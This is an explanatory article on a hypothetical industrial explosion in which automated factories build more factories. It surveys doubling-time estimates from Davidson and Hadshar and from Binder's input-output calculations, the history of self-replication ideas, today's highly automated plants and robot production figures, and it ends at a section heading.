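# Robots building robots: how fast automated industry could grow and whether people could control it

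## What does it mean for robots to build robots?

An industrial explosion is a hypothetical period in which physical industry drives its own growth, as automated factories build more automated factories and the mines, power plants and robots they need. It requires full automation, meaning that machines can do every task involved in making more machines, with no human labour. Nothing like this exists today, although robots in some plants cut, carry and test the parts of other robots. People study the subject because AI might one day automate the remaining tasks.

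### Why extra machines need extra workers

If the owner of a workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists buys ten more lathes and hires nobody, output rises a little but doesn't double. A machinist can sometimes mind two jobs, and a broken lathe no longer stops anyone. Roughly the same holds for a whole economy. People can add to its capital stock (the machines, buildings, power plants and robots that production uses) by setting aside part of what they make, but they can't add workers that way. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an explainer from a careers-advice charity, bases its case for explosive growth on this difference.

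A textbook formula gives a rough sense of the size of the effect. Output is Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), where K is capital, L is labour, A is technology, and a is roughly the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts that share at around a quarter. With a = 0.25 and a fixed workforce, doubling the number of machines raises output by 19%. Doubling it ten times gives the economy 1,024 times as many machines but less than six times as much output. Long before that point, replacing worn-out machines would use up everything the economy could set aside. The formula is crude and the exponent is debatable, but we should expect diminishing returns like these wherever machines need people to run them.

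If robots can do the workers' jobs, factories can make labour as well as capital. L then grows along with K, and doubling both doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale. The growth rate is the yearly output per unit of capital, times the reinvestment share (the part of output that goes into new capacity instead of consumption), minus the share of capital that wears out each year. None of these terms shrinks just because industry gets bigger, at least until land, energy or materials run short.

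Davidson and Hadshar (2025) point out in *The Industrial Explosion* that only a small fraction of physical capital makes more physical capital. The rest makes food, clothes, cars and so on. This is another reason capital grows slowly today, and full automation wouldn't remove it, because somebody would still have to choose to build factories instead of consumer goods.

### What it is that replicates

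Davidson and Hadshar expect robots to be built by a whole array of machines, spread over many factories, each producing parts for machines that produce parts for other machines. Only the array as a whole would be able to reproduce itself. They think individual robots probably won't be able to build copies of themselves, although the term "self-replicating robots" suggests that they would.

The motor in a robot's shoulder contains copper wire. The wire comes from a mill, which gets its copper from a smelter, which gets its ore from a mine. The mine uses excavators, which also contain motors. Every step uses electricity, so more robots also require more power plants. Robots need computer chips too, and chip factories depend on some of the most intricate machines anyone makes. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the automated economy would itself have to extract materials, make parts and robots,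 build factories and power plants, and produce the chips for training the AI that controls the robots.

A robot that can assemble other robots is only a small part of robots building robots, because the other steps in production still need people. Different machines can do different steps, so no single robot has to be a generalist. Davidson and Hadshar expect many humanoid robots early on, since most existing equipment fits human bodies, and then a shift towards specialised machines as designers stop building around the human frame. The production network can't keep growing much faster than its slowest-growing essential part. If the number of robots doubled every year but the number of transformers doubled every five, there would soon be too little power to run all the robots, unless someone found a substitute for the transformers.

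### Doubling times

The usual measure of growth speed here is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. At a continuous growth rate of r per year, the doubling time is 0.693/r years, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years. One that doubles every year has a continuous growth rate of 69%.

Because the growth compounds, one complete industrial complex becomes 2, then 4, then 8, and 1,024 after ten doublings. That takes roughly 230 years at 3% annual growth, but twenty years if the doubling time is two years, a number chosen here purely for illustration.

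Most of the growth in such a run comes near the end. The tenth doubling adds 512 complexes, one more than the previous nine combined, so half the final industry is built in the last two of the twenty years. People who wait until the industry looks big before reacting will have one doubling time before it is twice as big.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of machine reproduction in the late 1940s. A machine that copies itself seems to need to contain a complete description of itself, which sounds like an infinite regress. Von Neumann avoided this by using the description twice. A constructor follows it to build the offspring, then a copier duplicates it without interpreting it and puts the duplicate into the offspring. Arthur Burks completed and published the work in 1966 as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. The work offers little insight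 into industry, because in the physical version of von Neumann's model the parts are already lying around, ready for use.

In 1980, engineers at a NASA summer study, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, sketched a factory for the Moon that nobody went on to build. It would dig up lunar soil, refine it, make parts and assemble a second factory. Their central problem was closure, meaning how much of what it needs the factory can make itself. They allowed for bringing a small share of hard-to-make items, such as electronics, from Earth.

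The economist Robin Hanson approached the question through growth theory rather than engineering. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), he used a simple growth model in which machines could substitute for workers as well as assist them. Once substitution dominated, growth rates in his model rose by a factor of ten or more. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, then discussed the engineering and the economics together in interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 and with 80,000 Hours in 2024. He described how AI might at first direct human workers, how car plants might convert to making robots, and how fast the robots might multiply. Davidson and Hadshar's paper, published by Forethought, an Oxford institute that studies the effects of AI, is the fullest attempt so far to describe this process stage by stage. They call it a rough research note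 and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

### The three stages

Davidson and Hadshar's sequence begins with **AI-directed human labour**. AI that can plan and give advice but doesn't yet have good robots would direct people instead. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, perhaps just a phone, and the AI would coach each of them in real time, redesign the factory's processes and coordinate many people on complicated projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold: 2x from bringing ordinary workers up to the level of the best, 3x from running firms as well as the top firms, and 2x from office workers moving into manual jobs once AI does their old work. That estimate looks too high, because the factors overlap (top firms are productive partly because they have good workers and equipment) and ten times the output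 also needs roughly ten times the raw materials. Either way, the gain happens once and doesn't feed back into further growth, because people can only work so well and there are only so many of them.

**Fully autonomous robot factories** come next, where robots build more robots without human labour. Davidson and Hadshar envisage a gradual transition in which robots take a growing share of physical work and people keep the tasks where they still have a strong advantage, until no such tasks are left. The early robots might well specialise in making more robots, because that would be their most valuable use.

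The last stage is **nanotechnology**, machinery that builds things at the scale of atoms. The argument for it is that small things reproduce faster, as bacteria do compared with larger organisms. A small object also has more surface for its volume, so it can take in material faster relative to its mass. Designers who wanted faster growth would therefore keep making the machines smaller. This is by far the most speculative of the three stages. Bacteria show that tiny replicators are possible, but nobody has shown that people could make ones that build power plants on request.

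Davidson and Hadshar add that none of this is inevitable, since people may choose to stop at some point.

### Why it would lag behind software

They expect this to begin after an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems speed up the research that improves AI systems. Thinking tasks are easier to automate than physical ones. AI research covers a fairly narrow range of work, produces plenty of written records to train on, and happens inside computers, which avoids mechanical failures and spills. Data on how to do physical jobs is expensive to collect.

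They also expect it to run more slowly, for two reasons, one stronger than the other. The first is the present pace of improvement. AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and algorithms double in efficiency in a year or less, while robots, they guess, double in efficiency every one to four years. The robot estimate relies on a Goldman Sachs estimate of falling costs, and at the fast end of its range robots improve faster than chips. But gains in chips and algorithms multiply, and together they imply a doubling about every eight months, faster than anything in the robot range.

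The other reason is delay, and this seems much harder to dispute. A developer that has trained an AI system can run millions of copies at once, but if someone perfected a humanoid robot tomorrow, producing millions of them would take years. Building a complex factory also generally takes longer than a training run, which takes months. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise expect a fairly gradual start, because people would have to help make the first capable robots. According to 80,000 Hours, the lag would also create pressure to build robots, because AI confined to computers would eventually run out of useful work there and robotics would become the most profitable activity in the world.

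### The most automated plants of 2026

The Japanese company FANUC, which makes industrial robots and machine-tool controls, already uses its robots to make parts for more robots. According to the company's *Introduction of Factories*, the shops that machine parts for its robots and machine tools can run unmanned for long hours, including nights and weekends. Robots assemble its servo amplifiers, the units that drive the motors, from mounting the circuit boards through to testing. Finished robots are moved to the test area and tested automatically. People still work on heavy parts and spindles, which they assemble alongside collaborative robots (arms designed to work safely next to a person).

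Chinese plants show a similar split. At Shenyang Machine Tool, a dozen or so huge machining centres run round the clock in a "dark factory", one that can operate with the lights off, and carts on rails deliver the workpieces. Machine tools matter more here than most products because they make other machines. 邹 (2026), in *市场最前沿·工厂探“新”丨老牌机床制造企业的“黑灯”实践*, reported for the state news agency Xinhua that the night shift now consists of an inspector watching screens in a monitoring room. Automation has also reached ore processing, at the start of the supply chain. Another Xinhua report, *探访“黑灯工厂”* by 武 and 洪 (2026), describes a plant where robots inspect and clean and the staff run everything from a control centre two kilometres away. Both are showcase sites in state media, so they are stronger evidence that this level of automation is possible than that it is common.

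The plant that comes closest to robots building robots opened on 12 September 2026 in Liuzhou, where the Chinese company UBTECH makes humanoid robots. According to UBTECH's announcement, relayed in The Free Press Journal's *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory*, the company's own robots unload, stack and move materials, and the line can finish a robot every ten minutes. TechRadar's *China’s UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot* notes that the final-assembly robots work alongside human operators. MixNews' *Роботы делают роботов* (2026) points out that UBTECH hasn't disclosed how much of the work robots do on their own, and that 10,000 robots a year is planned capacity, not yet actual production. At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots would take about 1,700 hours, or one ordinary day shift for a year, whereas a plant that could run without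 people would presumably run at night too.

The jobs people still do tend to involve floppy, heavy or awkward things. In car plants, the steps that manufacturers have not yet automated are fitting cable harnesses and installing the interior, according to Vezess' *Elveszik az autógyártók munkáját* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a report in Automotive News Europe. The same article cites a forecast by the research firms Gartner and Warburg Research that a car plant with no people on the assembly line will open by 2030.

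Reliability is another, less visible obstacle. Yaskawa, a Japanese robot maker, has AI-equipped robots assembling other AI-equipped robots in a factory that reached full operation in July 2026. Fukuoka Now's *Yaskawa uses AI robots to build AI robots* reports that letting the robots retry on their own raised the success rate for fastening screws from 99% to more than 99.9%. This difference matters in a product with many screws. If a product has a hundred screws and failures are independent, a 99% success rate leaves nearly two products in three with at least one bad screw that somebody has to find and fix, while 99.9% reduces that to about one in ten.

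People also do nearly everything around the production line. At an excavator plant run by the Chinese manufacturer Zoomlion, robots handle production from cutting steel plate to testing, but teams of welding, robotics, vision and software engineers worked out how to make the line run, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's smart factory, machines think and see*. Separate, highly automated plants produce ore, machine tools, excavators and robots, but people designed and built these plants, maintain them, and arrange the trade between them.

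People also decide what the plants make and whether to build another one. If machines took over the remaining jobs and industry began doubling every year or so, would people still control those decisions in practice? Would anyone outside the plants know how much had been built?

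## How fast could a fully automated industry double using today's methods?

The best current estimates of the doubling time are about a year if the industry reinvests everything it makes, and about two years if people consume a good part of the output. They are calculated from data on ordinary industry and assume full automation but no new production technology. They also assume steady growth in an economy that already has the right mix of mines, steelworks and machine shops. Reaching that mix from today's economy would take extra years.

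Researchers have estimated the doubling time by comparing the value of factories with their yearly output, by calculating how soon a robot would earn back its price, and by tracing what each industry buys from the others. The last method is by far the most thorough, but the first two are easier to follow and help explain where its estimates come from.

### Dividing factories by what they make

A factory worth $1 billion that produces $0.5 billion of new factories and machines a year takes two years to produce its own value. Davidson and Hadshar apply this reasoning to US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Dividing 5.4 by 2.6 gives a little over two years.

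The paper contains two errors that could confuse anyone checking this calculation. First, it gives both amounts in billions, which can't be right. Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which uses the same agency's accounts, puts all private plant and equipment in the US at about $27 trillion, and manufacturing must account for more than a five-thousandth of that. This error doesn't change the ratio. The second error matters more, because the summary table inverts the formula, showing output divided by capital, and anyone who used it as printed would get a doubling time of six months.

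The factories would take two years to produce their own value, but capital would double sooner if each new factory started work as soon as it was built. Capital would then grow continuously at a rate of 2.6/5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 1.4 years. If 8% of the capital wore out each year (a figure chosen here for illustration), the rate would fall to 0.40 and the doubling time would rise to 1.7 years.

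Davidson and Hadshar make different adjustments. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, but they expect this to slow growth only slightly, because determined builders have done it faster. Labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, and an automated plant would need robots to replace those workers, but they expect running the plant at night to more than make up for this. They also think having very capable AI manage the machines could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings their estimate to roughly one year or less.

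The management gain accounts for most of the reduction in doubling time from two years to one, and it is the least certain number in the calculation. It rests on the same overlapping comparisons as their tenfold estimate for AI-directed human labour. Without it, the doubling time would be between one and two years.

The method also leaves out suppliers. Mines and power stations would have to double along with the factories, but the $5.4 trillion doesn't include their capital.

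### How soon a robot earns back its price

Davidson and Hadshar's other estimate starts with humanoid robots that drop from the sky, able to do any physical job as well as a person. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work day and night, which they count as three times the hours, and they assume it would be twice as productive per hour as an average worker. That makes $240,000 of work a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. (The formula for this method is upside down in the summary table too.)

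They don't believe the five-month estimate, because the robot's $100,000 price includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it. The factory's owner expects to recover that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubles every year, the number of factories must double too, and each factory must earn back its cost in one year instead of ten. That raises the factory's part of the robot's price tenfold. With a doubling time of two years, that part rises only fivefold. Two years looks affordable, because the robot does $480,000 of work in that time, and its price would reach $500,000 only if factory costs made up the whole of the original price.

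Doubling the number of robots in five months would also mean building factories in weeks, when a new one takes one or two years today. Davidson and Hadshar expect building that fast to cost far more, and doubt that anyone could do it without better technology. These corrections raise their estimate of the doubling time to between one and two years. But they think cheap AI might halve it, back to about a year or less, by replacing the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

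They rightly put less weight on this method than on the comparison of factories and output. It values a robot's work at a human wage, which is high because workers are scarce. With billions of robots, an extra one would no longer do $240,000 worth of work. The result also depends heavily on the price of the robot. Binder does a similar calculation with a $30,000 robot replacing labour at $30 an hour, and gets a payback time of six weeks. He doesn't conclude that the economy would double in six weeks, because cheap robots don't make steelworks or power stations any quicker to reproduce.

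Davidson and Hadshar summarize their results loosely, giving an initial doubling time on the order of a year in the main text and "a few years" at the end of the appendix. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, although these were small industries that could draw workers and materials from a much larger economy, which a whole economy can't do.

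### What the input-output tables record

Governments already collect the data for counting the suppliers. An input-output table is an official account of what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), a plain-language version of the argument, Binder recounts that Leontief used his tables in 1945 to project how much steel the US would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. (AGI here means AI that can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost.)

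The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into a table of the inputs each industry uses. For aluminium smelting, for example, the table shows how much electricity, ore and machining go into each dollar's worth of aluminium. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses the 2017 tables, which split the US economy into 398 industries. For each product, he requires that supply match use:

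output = inputs that other production uses up + replacements for worn-out capital + new capital

A complete account would add household consumption and exports. Binder sets both to zero, since he wants the fastest growth that is physically possible. If every industry grows at the same rate g, the new capital needed each year is g times the capital already in place, and the balance for all the industries together is

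x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of each industry's yearly output. For each dollar of yearly output, A gives the inputs used up, D the worn-out capital replaced each year, and B the stock of capital required. The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. It is the value of g that makes the balance hold for every industry at once, with every output positive. Solving for g also gives x, the mix of industry outputs that can sustain this rate.

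### An example with two industries

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose an economy has only a steelworks and a machine shop, and one kind of machine that can work in either. In the shop, each machine turns 10 tonnes of steel into one new machine a year. In the steelworks, each machine makes 40 tonnes of steel a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

If the shop has 100 machines, they make 100 machines a year and need 1,000 tonnes of steel, which takes another 25 machines in the steelworks, for a total of 125. Of the 100 new machines, 12.5 replace worn-out ones and 87.5 add to the stock. The economy therefore grows at 87.5/125 = 0.70 a year and doubles in 0.693/0.70 years, or just under one year.

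No other split gives faster growth. With 75 machines in the shop and 50 in the steelworks, there is more than enough steel, but the shop can make only 75 new machines, so growth drops to 0.50. With 110 in the shop and 15 in the steelworks, there is steel for only 60 new machines, and growth drops to 0.38.

A quicker way to get the same growth rate is to add up the machine time that goes into making one machine, counted along the entire supply chain. Each new machine takes one machine-year in the shop and a quarter of a machine-year in the steelworks, or 1.25 in total. One divided by 1.25 is 0.80, and subtracting 0.10 for wear gives a growth rate of 0.70 a year. Counting only the shop would give 0.90 and a doubling time of nine months, which is too fast. If the shop also needed electricity, and supplying it took another 0.35 machine-years per machine, the growth rate would fall to about 0.53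 and the doubling time would be 1.3 years.

Longer working hours have a large effect for the same reason. If every machine ran twice as many hours and made twice as much, building each new machine would take 0.625 machine-years. The growth rate would more than double, to 1.50 a year, if machines wear out with age rather than use. If the extra use made them wear out twice as fast, the growth rate would be 1.40 a year.

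Binder's calculation has the same structure, with 398 industries instead of two and many kinds of equipment instead of one.

### What Binder gets for the US economy

Binder first assumes that labour is free, which gives a von Neumann growth rate of 0.61 a year if plants keep their present hours. He then adds the cost of replacing workers by increasing each industry's purchases in proportion to its wage bill. Each physical job needs about a quarter of a $30,000 robot, because a robot works round the clock and does the work of about four people. Every job, physical or not, also needs computing. Using the researcher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain, Binder calculates that one $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, could replace about 130 workers.

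With these costs included, the rate falls only slightly, to 0.56 a year, which is a doubling time of 1.2 years. If plants stop only for maintenance and tool changes, as they might in a wartime emergency, the rate is 0.79 and the doubling time is about ten and a half months. Binder expects an automated economy to run its plants somewhat more of the time than that, since robots could do maintenance faster than people. If every plant ran every hour of the year, the rate would reach its limit of 1.26.

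Robots and computers have little effect because they would be a tiny part of this economy. In the fastest-growing mix, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%. Construction is nearly 20%, compared with under 5% today, and machinery is 17%, compared with about 1% today.

The costs of robots and computing are also the inputs that nobody can look up, so Binder tests what happens if both are ten times higher. The growth rate falls from 0.56 to 0.33 per year at present hours, and from 0.79 to 0.46 with near-continuous running. Doubling then takes 2.1 or 1.5 years, which is still extraordinarily fast. But Binder later wrote in his plain-language version that a tenfold increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly", which is hard to reconcile with a fall of about 40%.

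The range of possibilities also extends beyond tenfold. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain spans four orders of magnitude, so if the central estimate is near the middle, the top is about a hundred times higher. Writing under his forum name, djbinder conceded to a reader that computing costs a thousand times higher could strongly slow growth. He expects the effect to be temporary because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

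### Waiting for factories to open

In the two-industry example, a new machine starts work as soon as it is built. Real factories have a construction lag, the delay between committing materials to a plant and getting output from it. This lag matters far more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. At today's interest rates, a two-year delay adds about 10% to the cost of capital. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same materials could have more than doubled in that time if they had been put into something that worked immediately.

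The average delay is shorter than the construction time because builders pour the first concrete at the start but install the last machines just before opening. In a plant that takes a year to build, a typical piece sits idle for about six months. Binder tests how different delays would change his near-continuous rate of 0.79. If the inputs to buildings sit idle for a year on average and equipment starts immediately, the rate falls to 0.60. If the delay for buildings is two years, the rate falls to 0.49, and the economy doubles every 1.4 years.

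For his main result he assumes six months for structures and one month for equipment, which means a factory takes about a year to build. Most factories today take between one and two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. The assumption is therefore a bit optimistic by present standards but not far-fetched, and robot crews that work at night could build faster than he assumes.

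### Consuming some of the output

The von Neumann growth rate is an upper limit because it assumes people consume nothing beyond what production uses. Americans today consume about four-fifths of what the economy makes, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Binder argues that the share of output reinvested would rise steeply after full automation, since extra factories would no longer sit idle for lack of workers.

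To estimate how far, he uses the standard textbook model of a planner who weighs consumption now against more consumption later. In that model, the best growth rate is (g − ρ)/η, where g is the von Neumann rate, ρ is how much less the planner cares about each later year, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2. Binder's published results fit η = 1.5 and ρ = 0.1, so a von Neumann rate of 0.59 becomes an actual rate of about 0.32. The more patient people are, the higher the last row below would be.

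The table gives Binder's yearly growth rates from *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row also includes the complications from the rows above it. The doubling time in years is 0.693 divided by the growth rate.

| What the calculation includes | Present hours | Near-continuous running | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
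| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The mining and energy row doubles the capital needed for extraction, as a rough allowance for poorer ores and a move away from fossil fuels. With everything included, the doubling time is 2.2 years for the near-continuous economy and three years for the one with present hours.

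Binder's plain-language version gives a more optimistic doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. That implies a growth rate of 0.42 a year, half of 0.83, so it seems to leave out the construction lags and the costlier mining. With those included, the rate would be half of 0.59, and doubling would take 28 months.

Growth also depends on whether people take their half before or after worn-out machines are replaced. In the two-industry example, if people took half of all 100 new machines, 50 would remain, 12.5 of those would replace worn-out ones, and growth would be 0.30 per year, a doubling time of 2.3 years. If they took half of what was left after replacements, growth would be 0.35 per year, a doubling time of 2.0 years. Taking half of all new machines therefore cuts growth by more than half, and the gap between the two cases widens as replacements take up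 a larger share of production.

Once the share of net output going to people stabilized, their consumption would grow as fast as the factories, whatever that share was. For example, if the economy doubled every two years and half its net output went to people, the amount they received would also double every two years.

### Methods designed for machines

The estimates so far assume the production methods of 2017, which suited an economy where labour was expensive and people had to be on site. In the third part of his series, Binder estimates that using other methods, present or past, could raise the von Neumann rate to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. He starts from a rate of 0.68, which assumes that industry runs almost continuously and that AI eliminates permit delays and matches the fastest building times on record. This rate also accounts for the cost of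 robots and computing and for separate delays in each industry.

Binder is most confident in the change that removes whatever industry needs only because it employs people. A robot mine, for example, wouldn't need lunches, offices or a payroll department. He goes through the tables line by line, removing office buildings entirely and cutting vehicles and process buildings by 10% to account for things like drivers' cabs and locker rooms. This raises the growth rate to 0.88 a year, which gives a doubling time of about nine and a half months. The principle seems sound, though some of the cuts are guesses, such as how much of a firm's legal and accounting work exists to manage staff.

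Binder also models AI bringing average plants closer to the best ones. Plants near the top of an industry produce roughly 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs, and he assumes AI could close about a third of that gap. The effect on growth is modest because he attributes half of the gain to saving labour, which is worth little once labour is cheap.

Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment could help more. If the economy doubles every year, it grows about a billionfold over the life of a machine that lasts 30 years, so for nearly all of that time the machine adds very little to total output. It would be better to build a cheaper machine that wears out sooner and spend the savings on more machines. The savings are limited, though, because foundations still have to hold up the building and cables still have to carry the current. Binder's upper estimates of how much cheaper each kind of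 equipment could get were generated by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, based on the main components of each item. He says no measured data supports these estimates and doubts that engineers could reach them all.

Binder estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, so industries could also use many more robot workers and fewer expensive machines. He calculates the effect by extrapolating from studies of how factories respond to small changes in wages to a fall of more than 90%, and he warns readers not to take the resulting figures too seriously. With all four changes, the rate is 1.28 a year with moderate savings on equipment, and 1.41 with Claude's upper estimates.

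Binder computed the von Neumann growth rate from US tables going back to 1947 and found that it has more than halved since then. Industry replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each tonne of steel. A mill that needs fifty workers and little machinery is a poor investment at today's wages. If robots did the work, it could be a better investment than a modern mill that needs five workers and far more equipment.

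So he uses a computer program to select the production method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 that allows the fastest growth. It has a choice of years for 97 of the 398 products, mostly basic ones such as metals and electricity, because he could find a comparable product in at least some of the older tables. The program can't combine methods from different years within one industry, so an aluminium smelter from 1972 comes with the construction methods and legal services of 1972. Using only products that he could compare in physical units such as tonnes, and removing what exists for human workers, gives a growth rate of 1.12 a year, or a doubling time of about seven and a half months. Adding the less certain comparisons, the better management and the cheaper equipment raises the growth rate to between 1.69 and 1.84 a year, which shortens the doubling time to between four and five months.

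The older tables make the case for labour-intensive methods more convincing because people actually ran those mills, but the four-month figure is still uncertain. Binder considers the management gain the least certain part of the historical calculation, because he measured the gap between plants using recent data and doesn't know whether it was larger or smaller decades ago. Some of the old savings may also come from the older plants' lack of pollution controls. And nobody would build all this capital and then consume none of its output. If the owners consumed half of the net output, a doubling time of four to eight months would become eight to sixteen months. Binder also hasn't recalculated the effect of poorer ores for the new mix of methods.

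### How far to trust the tables

The tables measure goods in dollars rather than physical units such as tonnes and kilowatt-hours, but this does not by itself distort the growth rate. In the two-industry example, the rate is 0.70 whether steel costs $1 or $1,000 a tonne, because a change in price scales the steelworks' recorded output and the machine shop's recorded input by the same factor. The tables can mislead when a single entry covers different goods. A dollar of machinery might buy part of a simple conveyor or part of a precision lathe, and if fast growth requires a larger share of lathes, the category average no longer describes the machinery needed.

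The table of purchases covers 398 industries, but the accounts of how much capital each industry holds cover only about 70, so Binder gives each detailed industry the same capital per dollar of output as the broader group it belongs to. The estimated growth rate is very sensitive to this ratio. The accounts also record capital at its value after wear and age. A ten-year-old press may have lost half its value and still stamp as many parts as a new one, but a growing industry would have to build new presses. Using the reduced values probably makes the estimated growth somewhat too fast, although it is hard to tell by how much.

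Chips are the most contested case. A reader suggested that the most advanced chips, which need intricate equipment and long lead times, might be what an economy can't double every year. djbinder answered that chips are a small part of the capital this economy needs, even at pessimistic prices, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by building a bigger chip industry. He added that he hadn't looked into it in detail and that the problem might be hidden within a larger category. His calculation also treats the US as a closed economy, so it assumes that the US could make its imports by the methods of the nearest American industry. That is a large assumption for a product that American plants barely make.

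Other countries' accounts provide a partial check. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using a simpler division into 45 industries. Leaving out Ireland and the UK, where he found problems with the data, the average was 0.54 a year, the same as the US figure from that division. Germany's figure was 0.39 and France's was 0.68, or doubling times of 1.8 years and one year. German and French factories surely don't differ that much, so most of this gap probably reflects how each country's statisticians value capital. The gap is a reasonable guide to how wrong any single figure could be. China, the world's largest manufacturer, isn't an OECD member and isn't in the comparison.

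The age of the data matters less. If the von Neumann growth rate roughly halved over the seventy years to 2017, it fell by about 1% a year, and at that pace it might have fallen by another tenth in the nine years since.

It is harder to judge whether the calculations contain mistakes. Binder published them as a series of online posts. He says he wrote the appendices, which contain the methods, with heavy help from AI, and that they are less polished than the main text. In May 2026 he revised the costs of robots and computing, which moderately lowered the growth rates. The worked example shows that the basic method is simple enough to follow by hand, but the results depend on correctly matching thousands of entries across different government tables.

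The agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the groups that produced them were not fully independent. Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the comparison of factories and output, and Binder thanks Davidson for comments on his own calculation. Fin Moorhouse gave feedback on Davidson and Hadshar's paper and later interviewed Binder for Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*. Both the factory comparison and the input-output calculation use accounts from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, so they are close to being a rough and a detailed version of one estimate. Since both give a doubling time of about a year, their agreement mainly shows that the added detail doesn't change the result much.

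In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically, even if research were not automated. This supports the claim that growth would speed up a great deal once machines could make more machines, but it does not support any particular doubling time.

None of these methods can show how likely full automation is. The person who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview on the Effective Altruism Forum liked Binder's work but thought it showed that an industrial explosion was possible and very little about whether one would happen. Binder makes a similar distinction. He argues that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect predicting that machines won't take over all the work, and he grants that they may be right about that.

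## How long would the build-up from today's factories take?

After full automation, the first doubling of the economy would probably take four years or more, even if later doublings took about one year each. This is mainly because today's economy doesn't have the mix of industries that fast growth requires. It also makes few robots that can do useful work, and few of the precision gears they need.

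### Current robot production

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast production had been doubling since 2022. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, published their report, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
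| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Denain and Rivière doubt that humanoid production will keep doubling every six months, which would bring it to about 75 million a year by 2031. Going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million, and most buyers today want humanoids for research or publicity rather than work. They consider quadrupeds a better guide because people buy those for practical jobs such as inspection and security.

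Humanoid production grew almost as fast in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports that the total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, including 16,000 in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be about 54,000. That is 3.4 times Denain and Rivière's figure for 2025, which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

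Other counts differ widely. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives one research firm's count of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's count of more than 30,000, which covers only Chinese makers. Some of the disagreement probably comes from what each count includes. *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, gives just 7,000 humanoids for 2025, but it includes only full-size robots, taller than 140 cm, for commercial and professional use. Cheap home models could soon make up most of any broader count. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that one Chinese company, whose personal robots start at about $3,000, made 5,000 of them in two weeks, a pace of 130,000 a year.

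Few humanoids do factory work. In Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), Susanne Bieller, the IFR's secretary general, says that many of those sold in 2025 weren't doing productive work, and that carmakers were trying out a handful or at most a few dozen per plant. Most of the growth in shipments in late 2026 came from theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses were still running trials, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

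Installations of ordinary industrial robots, the kind used in today's automated plants, are growing much more slowly. Factories installed just over 600,000 in 2025, according to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The IFR forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029. At that rate, annual installations would double in ten years.

### If demand suddenly surged

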